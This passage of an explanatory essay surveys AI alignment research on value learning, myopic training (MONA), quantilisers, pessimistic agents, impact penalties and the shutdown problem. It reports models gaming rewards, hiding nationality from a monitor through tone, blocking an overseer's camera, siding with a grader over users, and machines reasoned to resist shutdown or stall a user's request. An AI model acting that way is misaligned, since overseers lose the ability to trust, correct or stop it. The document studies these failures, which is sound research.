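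The assistant's success depended on the model of human behaviour used in training, and Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight. Models that assumed people build almost perfectly predicted real players poorly and produced the worst assistants. The model they chose combined planning with imitation of real players, using data from 18 games by five people. This fits the earlier argument that a value learner needs a good account of how people depart from perfect rationality.

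They then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, a method that resembles the first stage of training a chatbot. With the better human model, AssistanceZero built 26 per cent of the house, while the imitator built 3 per cent. They did not test the full method of training on human feedback, arguing that people would find it hard to judge isolated moves such as a step to the left.

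Sixteen people also built houses alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitator and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7 and the human 4.0. They needed fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. AssistanceZero also responded well to correction. For example, if it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

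This is good evidence that a machine can be useful while uncertain about its goal and can treat correction as information about it, but it is much weaker evidence about the dispute between Russell and his critics. The houses were at most nine blocks long, eight wide and eight high, and each game lasted at most 1,500 steps. The score reached its maximum when the house was finished. The assistant had unlimited blocks, so it had no reason to gather resources. Its model could represent every possible house, so its hypotheses included everything people cared about.

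### Longer tasks and the wishes of the grader

Pihlakas and colleagues (2025) gave language models long simulated tasks in which more was not always better. The models had to keep some quantities near a target or balance several goals. They succeeded throughout some runs, but in others they began well, then started maximising a single quantity and usually did not recover, a failure that a short test would have missed. The models had clear instructions, so the failure did not come from a wrong estimate of what people wanted. This result suggests that describing a bounded goal to a system is not enough to make the system pursue it.

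Training can also change whose wishes a model follows. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (July 2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more often with the grader. The evidence comes from a single training run, but it points to a danger for value learning. Developers who reward a system for inferring people's preferences might instead produce one that infers what the grader will reward, and they couldn't tell the difference while the grader and the people agreed.

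### The missing experiment

No experiment has tested an explicit value learner acting over a long horizon at large scale. Such a test would need a system that tracks its uncertainty about people's preferences, can gather resources that make it more powerful, and keeps acting long after it has learned most of what it can. The experimenters would also have to omit something people care about from the system's hypotheses but include it in their own measure of success.

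A small version of this experiment looks feasible. The Minecraft players could care about both the house and the forest around it, while the assistant's model covered only buildings. The assistant could have endless building projects that each needed wood. Experimenters could vary the length of the game, let the players object in only some games, and count the trees left at the end. If the assistant spared the forest only when someone objected, that would show that the players' corrections worked but that the assistant had no restraint of its own. If it also spared the forest when nobody objected, the experimenters would still need to find out whether its uncertainty was responsible or the game had ended before it needed the wood.

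## Would a narrower or shorter objective solve the problem?

If the Minecraft assistant aimed only to help a player finish today's wall, it would have little reason to clear the forest, whatever it believed about the player's deeper values. The distinction between ambitious and narrow learners goes back to Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* (2015), which describes an ambitious learner as one that could go on pursuing a person's goals after her death. A narrow learner learns the smaller goals she has now, such as fixing one bug in a program without introducing others. It may correct what she would recognise as mistakes, but it won't pursue very different short-term goals even if it expects them to serve her better in the long run.

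The narrow project looks much easier. An ambitious learner must work out how people balance their own welfare against other people's, though they give inconsistent answers even to simple questions about this, and it must extrapolate to technologies that nobody has invented. A narrow learner succeeds if it does at least as well as the person would and any improvements it makes are ones that people would reliably accept.

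### A year of investments

Suppose a company has $10 million to spare, and its treasurer asks a machine to manage the money for a year. The machine can buy government bonds that return 4 per cent a year, or a property fund that returns 9 per cent a year but keeps 20 per cent of any withdrawal. (The figures are invented.)

| Years until withdrawal | Bonds | Property fund, after the charge |
|---|---|---|
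| 1 | $10.4m | $8.7m |
| 5 | $12.2m | $12.3m |
| 20 | $21.9m | $44.8m |

A narrow learner infers that the treasurer wants a safe return and easy access to the money, so it buys bonds. An ambitious learner might infer that the owners hope to leave the company to their grandchildren, so it buys the fund. The ambitious learner could well be right, and the owners might thank it.

Three months later, the treasurer decides to spend the money on new premises. The narrow learner sells the bonds. The ambitious learner compares her request with its estimate of what the owners really want, and by that estimate, spending the money now would waste $2 million and decades of growth. If it is confident enough in the estimate, it has a reason to argue or delay, and even before she asked, it had a reason to make the money hard to withdraw.

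Suppose the fund makes its profits by evicting tenants. This would horrify the owners, but neither machine's hypotheses include any preference about tenants. The narrow learner avoids the fund only because of the withdrawal charge. Without the charge, the fund would be worth $10.9 million after a year and both machines would buy it. Narrowing the objective doesn't add the missing preference, but it does leave the machine with no long-term plan to protect, so the treasurer can take the money out, though she will only know to do so if she hears about the evictions.

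### Why a rough idea of people might be enough

Christiano groups narrow learners with approval-directed agents, which do whatever the user would most approve of, and imitation learners, which do what the user would tell them to do. He calls all three act-based agents because they focus on what the user wants done now.

Christiano argues that such agents tolerate error. A machine needs only the vaguest understanding of people to predict that the user would not approve of a plan that kills her, would not order it, and could not achieve any of her present goals if it succeeded. An ambitious learner could predict this too, but it would weigh her objection against its estimate of the far future, and a modest error in that estimate could outweigh her objection. Christiano pictures the right interpretation of human preferences as surrounded by a huge crater of interpretations that are good enough.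 A machine that starts with any of these will ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating her, and her answers will gradually lead it to the right interpretation.

Yudkowsky objected that a machine trained to predict people might generalise badly. It might conclude that people approve of whatever maximises some utility function, get the function wrong, and kill its users because that scores best. Christiano answered that this would be a comically bad prediction of what people approve of, so the risk depends on how hard it is for a machine to recognise that the prediction is bad, or at least doubtful.

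Ryan Carey's reservation is harder to dismiss. A rough idea of approval may be good enough if a machine chooses among things people ordinarily do, but the optimiser's curse returns if it searches a much larger space for the act with the highest estimated approval. The crater therefore protects best against catastrophes that are easy to recognise, and much less against the property fund, whose harm the user doesn't see.

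Christiano accepts the related limit that act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users. The users need to be roughly the machines' intellectual peers. He thinks they could manage this by getting help from other act-based agents and by taking days over decisions that a machine makes in seconds. He intends the arrangement to last only until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than it is now.

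Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, compared three designs for goal-directed systems. The table applies them to the company's money.

| Design | What it does | With the $10 million | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-learning sovereign | Infers human values and optimises for them, learning more when that is worthwhile | Invests for whatever it thinks the owners ultimately value | A wrong estimate could be catastrophic |
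| Reduced-impact genie | Carries out a concrete task, disturbs the world little and accepts shutdown | Earns a year's return with few side effects | It needs some grasp of human values to know what counts as a disturbance |
| Automated philosopher | Helps people clarify their own ideas | Helps the owners decide what the money is for | Nobody has specified it in detail |

The sovereign is the closest to Russell's proposal. Taylor thought a sovereign too error-prone to be the first advanced AI anyone builds, and reported that everyone Taylor had asked at MIRI agreed. The genie makes better use of uncertainty, because it doesn't have to find out which values are right if it can choose a plan that counts as low-impact under a wide variety of them. For example, buying bonds disturbs very little whether the owners care most about their grandchildren, their tenants or next month's wages.

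### When the user is asleep

Wei Dai, who has written on AI alignment, asked what a narrow learner would do if circumstances changed and it couldn't reach the user. Suppose the machine has learned that the company values dollars, and the dollar collapses overnight. If the machine has learned only a list of what things are worth, it might sell everything else the company owns for dollars before the treasurer wakes up. Shah replied that a machine unsure of what the user wants could keep the user's options open until it could ask, since that helps whatever the user wants.

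Dai doubted that a machine could learn to do this without knowing her final goals. Anyone who knows multiplication can easily extend a big multiplication table, but to someone who doesn't, it is a long list of unrelated facts. Similarly, foreign currency, a line of credit and a good reputation all keep a company's options open, but a machine that doesn't know what the company is for may not see what they have in common, or which to protect first.

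Shah answered that a narrow learner could know something about final goals, such as that people want to stay alive and be happy, without turning that knowledge into a function to maximise. Good human assistants seem to work in much this way. But Shah called these ideas speculation, and granted that with a short enough horizon a machine might do better by betting on the most likely goal. This concession matters because shortening the horizon then removes a reason for caution as well as a reason for seizing power.

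### How short is short-term?

The treasurer may want now a pension scheme that will still be solvent in forty years, and a machine that serves this wish has to plan forty years ahead. Christiano's examples of goals for a narrow learner include acquiring resources and keeping control of one's AI systems. Dai complained that Christiano seemed to mean very small goals when arguing that such systems were safe, but much broader ones, such as gaining flexible influence, when arguing that they could compete.

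Christiano says act-based agents should serve "short-term preferences-on-reflection", meaning what the user would want to happen next if she had thought about it for long enough. He treats narrow value learners as a component for training such agents, too limited to compete by themselves. *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* illustrates the phrase with the chess program AlphaZero. Its long-term preference is to win, its short-term preference is the move its neural network immediately suggests, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it chooses after a very long search. With enough reflection, the value of a move becomes the true probability of winning after making it. A perfect act-based agent would then play as well as a machine that cared only about winning, and the two would be hard to tell apart in practice.

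Christiano largely agrees, saying that "short" matters mostly because of the ways a machine's estimate can be imperfect. Dai pointed out that this can interfere with correction, since the machine will resist being switched off if it believes the treasurer would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano thinks a well-calibrated machine that understood people would be right, on average, when it refused. This is close to Vendrov's defence of updated deference, and it leaves the treasurer with the same difficulty in telling whether the machine is right.

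### Keeping up with far-sighted rivals

A system that looks only a few steps ahead may perform worse. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) shows that when an agent looks k steps ahead in a task of H steps, its worst-case shortfall grows in proportion to H/(k + 1). In a task of 100 steps, looking nine steps ahead instead of four cuts that ratio from 20 to 10. In the worst case, the decisive rewards lie just beyond the steps the agent considers. Most tasks won't be like that, but a competitor that looks further ahead would have an incentive to make them so.

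In *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, Taylor proposed a way for an assistant to keep its user from falling behind others. Suppose the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, nobody knows which, and each solar panel absorbs only one colour. If 60 per cent of all panels bought absorb green light, the assistant spends 60 per cent of its user's budget on green panels and the rest on blue ones. A user who accounts for a tenth of all spending then gets a tenth of the energy in either case, without the assistant having to judge which colour is likelier or find out what she thinks.

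Taylor suggests copying a rival's discount rate in the same way. That would protect the user's share of power, but the machine would also gather resources as patiently as the rival does. Its safety would then depend on whether it had learned what it means for the user to stay in control of those resources. Christiano thinks a machine could learn a robust version of that concept, since it could keep asking its users questions as conditions changed.

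### Rewarding one step at a time

Developers can also shorten the horizon during training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method whose full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to its own reward and the rewards that follow it. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will turn out to be:

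ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval now

Suppose the investment machine earns a reward for each quarter's reported profit. In the first quarter it could adopt an accounting method that inflates the profit in every later report. Ordinary training credits that change with all the later rewards. MONA credits the change only with the first quarter's profit and the treasurer's opinion of it. She would have little reason to rate such an odd change highly, even if she couldn't say what was wrong with it.

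Farquhar and colleagues prove that, when choosing an action, a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the current state, reward and approval, but not any later states or rewards. It can still gain by misleading the overseer within a single step. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the finished system will be indifferent to how long it runs, because the model may have learned long-term aims from another part of its training.

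They tested the method on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, in two tasks. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and most of its reward came from passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivial. For example, if the correct answer to every test of a triangle-checking program is "true", a program that always answers "true" will pass. Models trained this way received high rewards, but their programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Models trained with MONA received lower rewards but wrote better programs.

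In the other task, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its own summary. In the data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although a monitor found almost no mention of it. In one example, the model described the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the model scored about as high as it could without using nationality. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but after ordinary training the model still hid it, probably because earlier safety training had made it reluctant to mention the subject.

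The remaining test was a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera then ends the game. But it can earn twice the reward by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. As Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the optimisation horizon, the agent became more likely to block the camera. When they made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all.

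In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) gives figures for neural-network agents from the original project's data and adds runs in which a simple learned model supplied the approval.

| Training | Blocked the camera | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

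The last row is weak evidence of safety, as Heath acknowledges. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat, and this one trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. More training might make it competent or teach it to block the camera. But developers can't get exact approval for most real tasks, so the last row is closer to the situation they would face.

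### What approval lets through, and what it costs

Approval that depends on actual outcomes brings back the incentive that MONA was meant to remove. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a second, unchanging model finish each case and used the resulting score as approval. The first model soon learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the second model acted on it.

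An overseer's imagination can have a similar effect. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) discussed an objection that Richard Ngo had raised in 2020 with Lindner, one of MONA's designers. In the objection, a machine writes the opening paragraph of a book, and the overseer approves after imagining the finished book selling well, without realising that it will be propaganda for AI. Filan observed that the danger arises when an overseer foresees the success but not the means, and not when they foresee everything or nothing. Lindner agreed, but thought this combination unlikely when a person thinks a plan through, and more likely when the overseer relies on something like a prediction market. The treasurer and the property fund seem to be a fairly ordinary case of it, since the treasurer can't learn about evictions from a forecast of 9 per cent.

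MONA also gives up some performance. Farquhar and colleagues cite Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled experts and later proved brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have rewarded it in advance. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, replied that commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. People can often recognise a good idea that they would never have had themselves. Farquhar and colleagues prove a modest version of this claim. If approval measures how well an expert would do from the resulting position, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert.

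A longer horizon doesn't always bring better results, either. They construct a decision problem in which an agent looking one step ahead scores 91 and an agent looking two steps ahead scores −91, because the path that looks best over two steps ends badly. For the same reason, they can't guarantee that a short-sighted agent will never happen upon a long-term trick, but they expect this to be much rarer than when training rewards the trick directly.

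Developers also have to decide how long a step should be. Lindner suggests the longest step in which the model couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. For example, developers might judge an agent's approach after an hour instead of waiting for a day's work. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose mistakes developers could still mostly detect and repair. They meant it for much more capable systems. Such systems could do more damage in an hour, so they would need shorter steps, and people would have to judge them more often while being less able to follow what they were doing.

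## Can a more cautious decision rule make uncertainty restrain the machine?

Once a machine expects to learn nothing more about what people want, averaging over its hypotheses gives it no extra reason to hold back, and giving it a short-term objective won't suit every task. Several researchers have therefore changed the machine's decision rule.

### Choosing among ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor's quantiliser starts from a base distribution, which lists possible actions and how likely a trusted person would be to take each one. The machine ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. It imitates the person when q is 1 and becomes a maximiser as q approaches 0.

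Picking from the top tenth makes any action at most ten times as likely as it was for the person. Expected harm is therefore at most ten times the person's level, or 1/q times for a top fraction q, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. The limit covers even harms that nobody has described. Suppose a fund evicts its tenants, and human treasurers buy it 1 per cent of the time. A maximiser might buy it every time, but a quantiliser with q at 0.1 would buy it at most 10 per cent of the time, even if its hypotheses include nothing about tenants.

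Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, calculates the true value that the machine can guarantee by subtracting the largest possible hidden harm from the expected proxy score. In an invented example, the person's actions have proxy scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 and do hidden harm worth 1 on average.

| q | Average proxy score | Largest expected hidden harm | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
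| 1 | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 0.14 | 93 | 7.1 | 85.9 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 10 | 85 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 1,000 | −900 |

The guarantee is strongest when q is about 0.14. Optimising harder than that can add at most 7 more points to the proxy score, while the possible harm grows without limit.

Carey points out that this calculation assumes the hidden effects are all harmful. If some of a person's ordinary actions have enormous hidden benefits and others have enormous hidden harms that cancel them out on average, a quantiliser might keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. When hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation keeps any guarantee. Carey thinks a fully general, autonomous machine would be in this situation, but leaves open whether a quantiliser suits some narrower tasks.

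The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. *New paper* considers the objection that a machine aiming only for a good result might build a maximiser to get it. A quantiliser based on human behaviour would rarely do this if people rarely do, but people now hand many decisions to optimising software. The quantiliser in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* has a uniform base distribution, which offers no protection because it makes drastic actions, such as seizing a power station, as likely as ordinary ones.

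### One step or a whole plan

A machine that acts repeatedly can apply the rule to each step or to its whole plan. For example, a machine might type six digits and have their sum as its proxy score. In the base distribution, every digit is equally likely. Typing 999999 sets off an explosion, which does not affect the score.

Random typing causes the explosion one time in a million. A machine that picks from the top tenth of the digits at each step always types 9 and so always causes the explosion. Over T steps, the limit on harm grows from 1/q to (1/q)^T, which is a million when q is 0.1 and T is 6.

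Applying the rule to whole codes keeps the chance of an explosion to at most one in 100,000, but lowers the score.

| Method | Average score, 6 digits | Average score, 600 digits | Largest increase in expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random typing | 27 | 2,700 | None |
| Top tenth of whole codes | About 39 | About 2,820 | 10 times |
| Top tenth at each step | 54 | 5,400 | 10^T times |

With 600 digits, the safer method scores less than 5 per cent higher than random typing. If each digit caused harm separately, choosing step by step would multiply the total harm by at most ten. The problem is harms that depend on a combination of steps, because a long plan has many more combinations.

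### Planning for the worst reading of the instructions

A cautious rule can also use the machine's uncertainty about its goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what she wants. In the paper's example, Alice designs a robot to cross dirt and grass to reach a target. She forgets about lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the function literally drives through the lava.

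Their method assumes that Alice tends to write reward functions that produce good behaviour in the world she has in mind. That world contains no lava, so she could have written the same function whatever she thinks of lava. The robot therefore can't infer her view of lava from the function and remains uncertain about it.

The robot still needs a suitable rule for acting on that uncertainty. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step, a shortcut across the lava takes 4 steps, and a detour takes 10. The robot thinks crossing the lava is equally likely to be worth −20, 0 or 20 points.

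| Value of crossing lava | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −24 | −10 |
| 0 | −4 | −10 |
| 20 | 16 | −10 |
| Average | −4 | −10 |
| Worst case | −24 | −10 |

A robot takes the shortcut if it maximises average reward, but the detour if it maximises worst-case reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose worst-case planning because averaging would have discarded the uncertainty they had calculated.

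In the simulations, the robot reliably avoided lava when it had a sensor for each terrain, and mostly avoided it when it had no lava sensor but took 50 raw measurements of each square. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The behaviour that the method reasoned from then depended on those labels, so it was harder to match with a reward function based on the raw measurements. The designer therefore doesn't have to list everything that matters, but anything she leaves out must show up in the machine's data.

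Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If one option counts as zero under every reading, the robot chooses it unless another option scores above zero under all of them. Designers can assign zero to the starting position, so that the robot tends to stay put when the readings disagree widely. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, lists comparison with a baseline as one way to compute a cautious plan.

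The method has no guarantee unless one of the hypotheses is close to the true reward function. The robot also avoids good surprises. If the unfamiliar squares held gold instead of lava, the numbers in the table would be the same and the robot would still go round them.

### Acting on the worst credible model

Michael Cohen, who later led the call to ban advanced long-term planners, developed a more general form of pessimism with Marcus Hutter in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent has many models of how the world works and what earns reward. At each step, it selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, then finds the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across them.

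The agent also has a mentor, who may be a person. It draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor decide if that estimate beats the agent's own worst-case result by a random margin, or if that worst case is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking for help falls towards zero. They also prove a safety result about any event that has never happened and that the models are able to detect. Over the agent's whole life, the chance that it is the first to cause the event is at most

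(1 − β) / w

Here w is the prior probability of a "doom" model, in which the world works as it really does until the event happens, and reward is zero from then on.

The proof relies on the event never having happened, which means no evidence can distinguish the doom model from the truth. If β is high enough to include the doom model, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. Nobody has to describe the event in advance, and the limit doesn't grow with the number of steps.

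This helps where the averaging machine failed. That machine spared an unlisted good when it assigned a 5 per cent probability to some unknown harm, but not when it assigned 1 per cent. A pessimistic machine with β at 0.995 would spare the good in both cases.

The agent must be far more pessimistic if the doom model is less probable. If w is one in a million and people will accept a 1 per cent risk, β must be at least 0.99999999. Letting the mentor act for a while first can raise w, because the agent becomes more confident in the true model, but the doom model for a complicated event is still improbable.

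The guarantee has other limits. The true world must be among the agent's models, and the full calculation is intractable except for very simple sets of models. The guarantee also applies to good events, so the agent would have left the eradication of smallpox to its mentor. And it doesn't protect against harms that have happened before. Landlords have evicted tenants many times, so the theorem wouldn't stop the agent from buying the property fund.

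The agent does more than copy its mentor, though. If choosing heads earns a reward of 1, choosing tails earns ½, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

### Making changes expensive

Designers can instead penalise side effects. Attainable utility preservation, the method behind the crate experiment described earlier, scores an action roughly as

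reward − λ × average change in the machine's ability to achieve other goals

where λ sets the size of the penalty and the comparison is with doing nothing. Breaking a vase reduces what the machine could achieve. Seizing a power station increases it. The penalty applies to changes in both directions, so it discourages the machine from keeping its options open by gathering power.

A fixed penalty can fail to restrain a machine with a long planning horizon. If seizing the power station incurs a one-time penalty of 100 and brings a gain of 1 a year, the gain exceeds the penalty when the machine plans more than 100 years ahead. A larger λ lengthens the horizon needed, but also increases the penalty on useful changes. Designers must also choose the other goals and define "doing nothing". Doing nothing is not a safe baseline for a machine that is already steering a ship.

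Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, keep safety as a separate objective and give losses more weight than gains. One of their rules changes a score x to

ln(x + 1) if x is positive, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

then adds up the results. A safety loss of 2 becomes about −6.4, so a gain in performance has to exceed roughly 594 to make up for it. In a small simulated world where an agent delivered bottles and could drop and break them, this rule learned faster than the best earlier method. A gain that accumulates for long enough will still pass 594. Another of their rules uses the second formula for gains as well, which caps any gain at 1, so that no improvement in performance could make up for that loss.

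### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers of language models already use a related method. They subtract a penalty from the reward, and the penalty grows with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new model and a base model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that how well this works depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors.

An optimiser can raise its average proxy score by about 10 points without writing better answers by producing answers overrated by 100 points one time in ten, or by 1,000 points one time in a hundred. In the table, the base model produces an error larger than t with probability 1/t² in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case.

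| Error exploited | How often | Divergence, heavy-tailed errors | Divergence, light-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy score while staying arbitrarily close to the base model and being no more useful than it. They do this by exploiting rarer and larger errors. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty on divergence lets true utility rise without limit.

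They tested two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models overrated and found some, but the base model was very unlikely to write it. Using that text 1 per cent of the time would therefore have meant a divergence of about 13 for a gain of about 0.02 points. This is reassuring about those models, but real errors are probably not independent of quality, and future reward signals may have heavier tails.

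Capping the reward removes the problem of heavy tails. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces each raw score with the answer's rank among the base model's answers, so even an extremely high score counts only as first place. With the penalty at 0.1, a common strength, only the top 23 per cent of answers become more likely. The formula for the best policy implies that no answer becomes more than about ten times as likely, so the policy is a softer version of a quantiliser with q at 0.1. But the limit applies to each answer separately, so an agent that gives many answers in a row has the same problem as the machine typing digits.

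The base model may also be less trustworthy than the people it imitates. Cohen, Bengio, Russell and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a careful imitator can't be sure what people would do in a new situation, so it must give some probability to actions they would never take. An optimiser can seek those actions out. In their theoretical model, any simple, unprecedented event gives the optimiser a chance to do this. Adding demonstrations reduces the problem extremely slowly, because simple new events keep happening.

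Their experiment used a language model as a teacher, rewarded when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. When total divergence was limited to 20 per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, so that the student said nothing either. A separate language model preferred the original teacher's conversations 89 per cent of the time. Silence was no less frequent in longer conversations with the same total limit. Switching to silence added to the divergence near the start, but staying silent afterwards added almost nothing.

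Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any credible model of the person gives it. Suppose one model gives A and B a probability of 50 per cent each, and another gives A 70 per cent and B 30 per cent. The imitator chooses A 50 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent of the time, and asks for help the remaining 20 per cent. If any credible model gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes it. Staying close to this imitator restrains a machine at least as much as staying close to the real person, provided that a correct model of the person is among the credible ones. Nobody yet knows how to build a good approximation of the imitator. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on an ensemble of models when mistakes could be catastrophic, because the models may all leave out the same possibility.

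### Aiming for enough

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues developed aspiration-based designs, in which people give the machine a target to hit instead of a quantity to maximise. At each step, the machine works out which expected totals it can still reach, chooses actions that average out at the target, and revises the target for the next step. If its model of the world is right and the target is attainable, it hits the target on average over the whole task.

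Suppose the treasurer asks for a 6 per cent return. Bonds pay 4 per cent, and the fund that evicts its tenants pays 9 per cent. The machine can meet the target on average by choosing bonds with 60 per cent probability and the fund with 40 per cent. It does not need to seek a 20 per cent return, but it will still buy the harmful fund fairly often.

A machine can usually meet a target in several ways, and Heitzig and colleagues suggest using that freedom to apply further safety criteria, such as avoiding unusual or disruptive actions. Much of the protection then comes from those criteria, so designers have to get them right. The target should also be modest, because Kwa and colleagues show that if errors are heavy-tailed and a machine picks at random among options that score above a threshold, raising the threshold far enough makes its choices no better than average.

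### What each rule limits

| Rule | What it limits | Over what horizon | What people must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiliser | Expected harm, to 1/q times the base level | One choice or one whole plan; (1/q)^T over T separate choices | The base distribution |
| Worst-case reading of the reward | Loss under the readings considered | The planned task | The set of readings and the reference point |
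| Pessimistic agent | The chance of being first to cause an event | The agent's whole life | The mentor and the set of world-models |
| Side-effect penalty | Nothing absolutely, but it makes change expensive | Until the benefits outweigh the penalty | The baseline, the other goals and λ |
| Base-policy penalty | Departure from the base policy | The whole task, if developers limit the total | The base policy, and errors without heavy tails |
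| Aspiration | The expected total, to the target | The whole task | The target, the world-model and any added safety criteria |

The pessimistic agent has the strongest guarantee for a machine with a long horizon, but nobody can run it in a complex world. Developers can already use base-policy penalties, which protect much less against a capable optimiser.

### When caution means doing nothing

All these rules become useless if designers make them strict enough. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the same trade-off between safety and usefulness for systems that act on uncertain predictions, for example in medicine. A system that never acts avoids causing harm but has no use, while one that maximises expected utility may accept a substantial chance of a bad outcome. Inaction is not always safe either, since a patient with a serious infection may die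 while the machine waits.

A broad prior makes paralysis more likely. If a machine's prior includes the possibility that people want the opposite of what they seem to want, every useful action looks terrible under some interpretation of their preferences. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments in which planning for the worst imaginable outcome did more harm than good. Their own agent ignores the least probable models for a similar reason, but one of those models may be the only one that includes a real danger.

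They address paralysis by having the machine ask for help, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also expect follow-up questions to be essential. For the pessimistic imitator, the cubes of the probabilities of asking at each step add up to a finite total over all time. A machine that asked with probability 1/√t at step t would satisfy this condition. It would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps, and by the end of them it would be asking only about once every thousand steps. That might be acceptable for an assistant, although Neth's example of the cautious gambler showed that a risk-averse machine may sometimes prefer not to hear the answer.

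Asking a mentor also helps only if the mentor can judge the plan, which is harder when the plan's effects take centuries to appear. And once a mentor has caused an event, that event has a precedent, so the pessimistic agent's guarantee no longer rules out the agent causing it too.

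## Can deference be built in instead of derived from uncertainty?

A machine that asks for help because it doubts its judgement will ask less often as it learns. Some researchers would rather design a machine that accepts shutdown regardless of what it believes about people's preferences. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) sets three requirements for such a machine. It should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems that show why a machine that meets the last requirement is likely to fail one of the others.

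### Why a useful machine tends to interfere

Suppose a machine expects that someone may press its button at the next step. It can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. The first theorem covers any machine that meets these conditions:

- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
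- If it prefers one outcome to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one.
- It doesn't care how probability is divided between outcomes it finds equally good.
- It has no objection to tampering with the button as such.

Such a machine tries to stop people from pressing its shutdown button whenever it prefers to keep running, and tries to get them to press it whenever it prefers to shut down. It lacks a reason to interfere only when it has no preference between the two.

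The second theorem shows how rarely that happens if the machine's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. Thornley imagines a machine that discovers between zero and five facts in a run, which may be short or long. To be useful, it must at least prefer more discoveries to fewer in runs of the same length. If it finds a short run with three discoveries exactly as good as a long run with three, it must prefer a long run with four to that short run, because any improvement breaks the tie. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long run involve a preference. Each of those preferences could give the machine a reason to interfere with the button.

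Interfering with shutdown usually uses up time and resources, which might deter the machine. The third theorem shows that a patient machine will sometimes interfere anyway. Suppose the machine prefers finding 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today, and has no preference between spending its last day idle and spending it switched off. It will then give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding tomorrow's 101. A more patient machine will sacrifice more, but a machine with no patience at all would be nearly useless.

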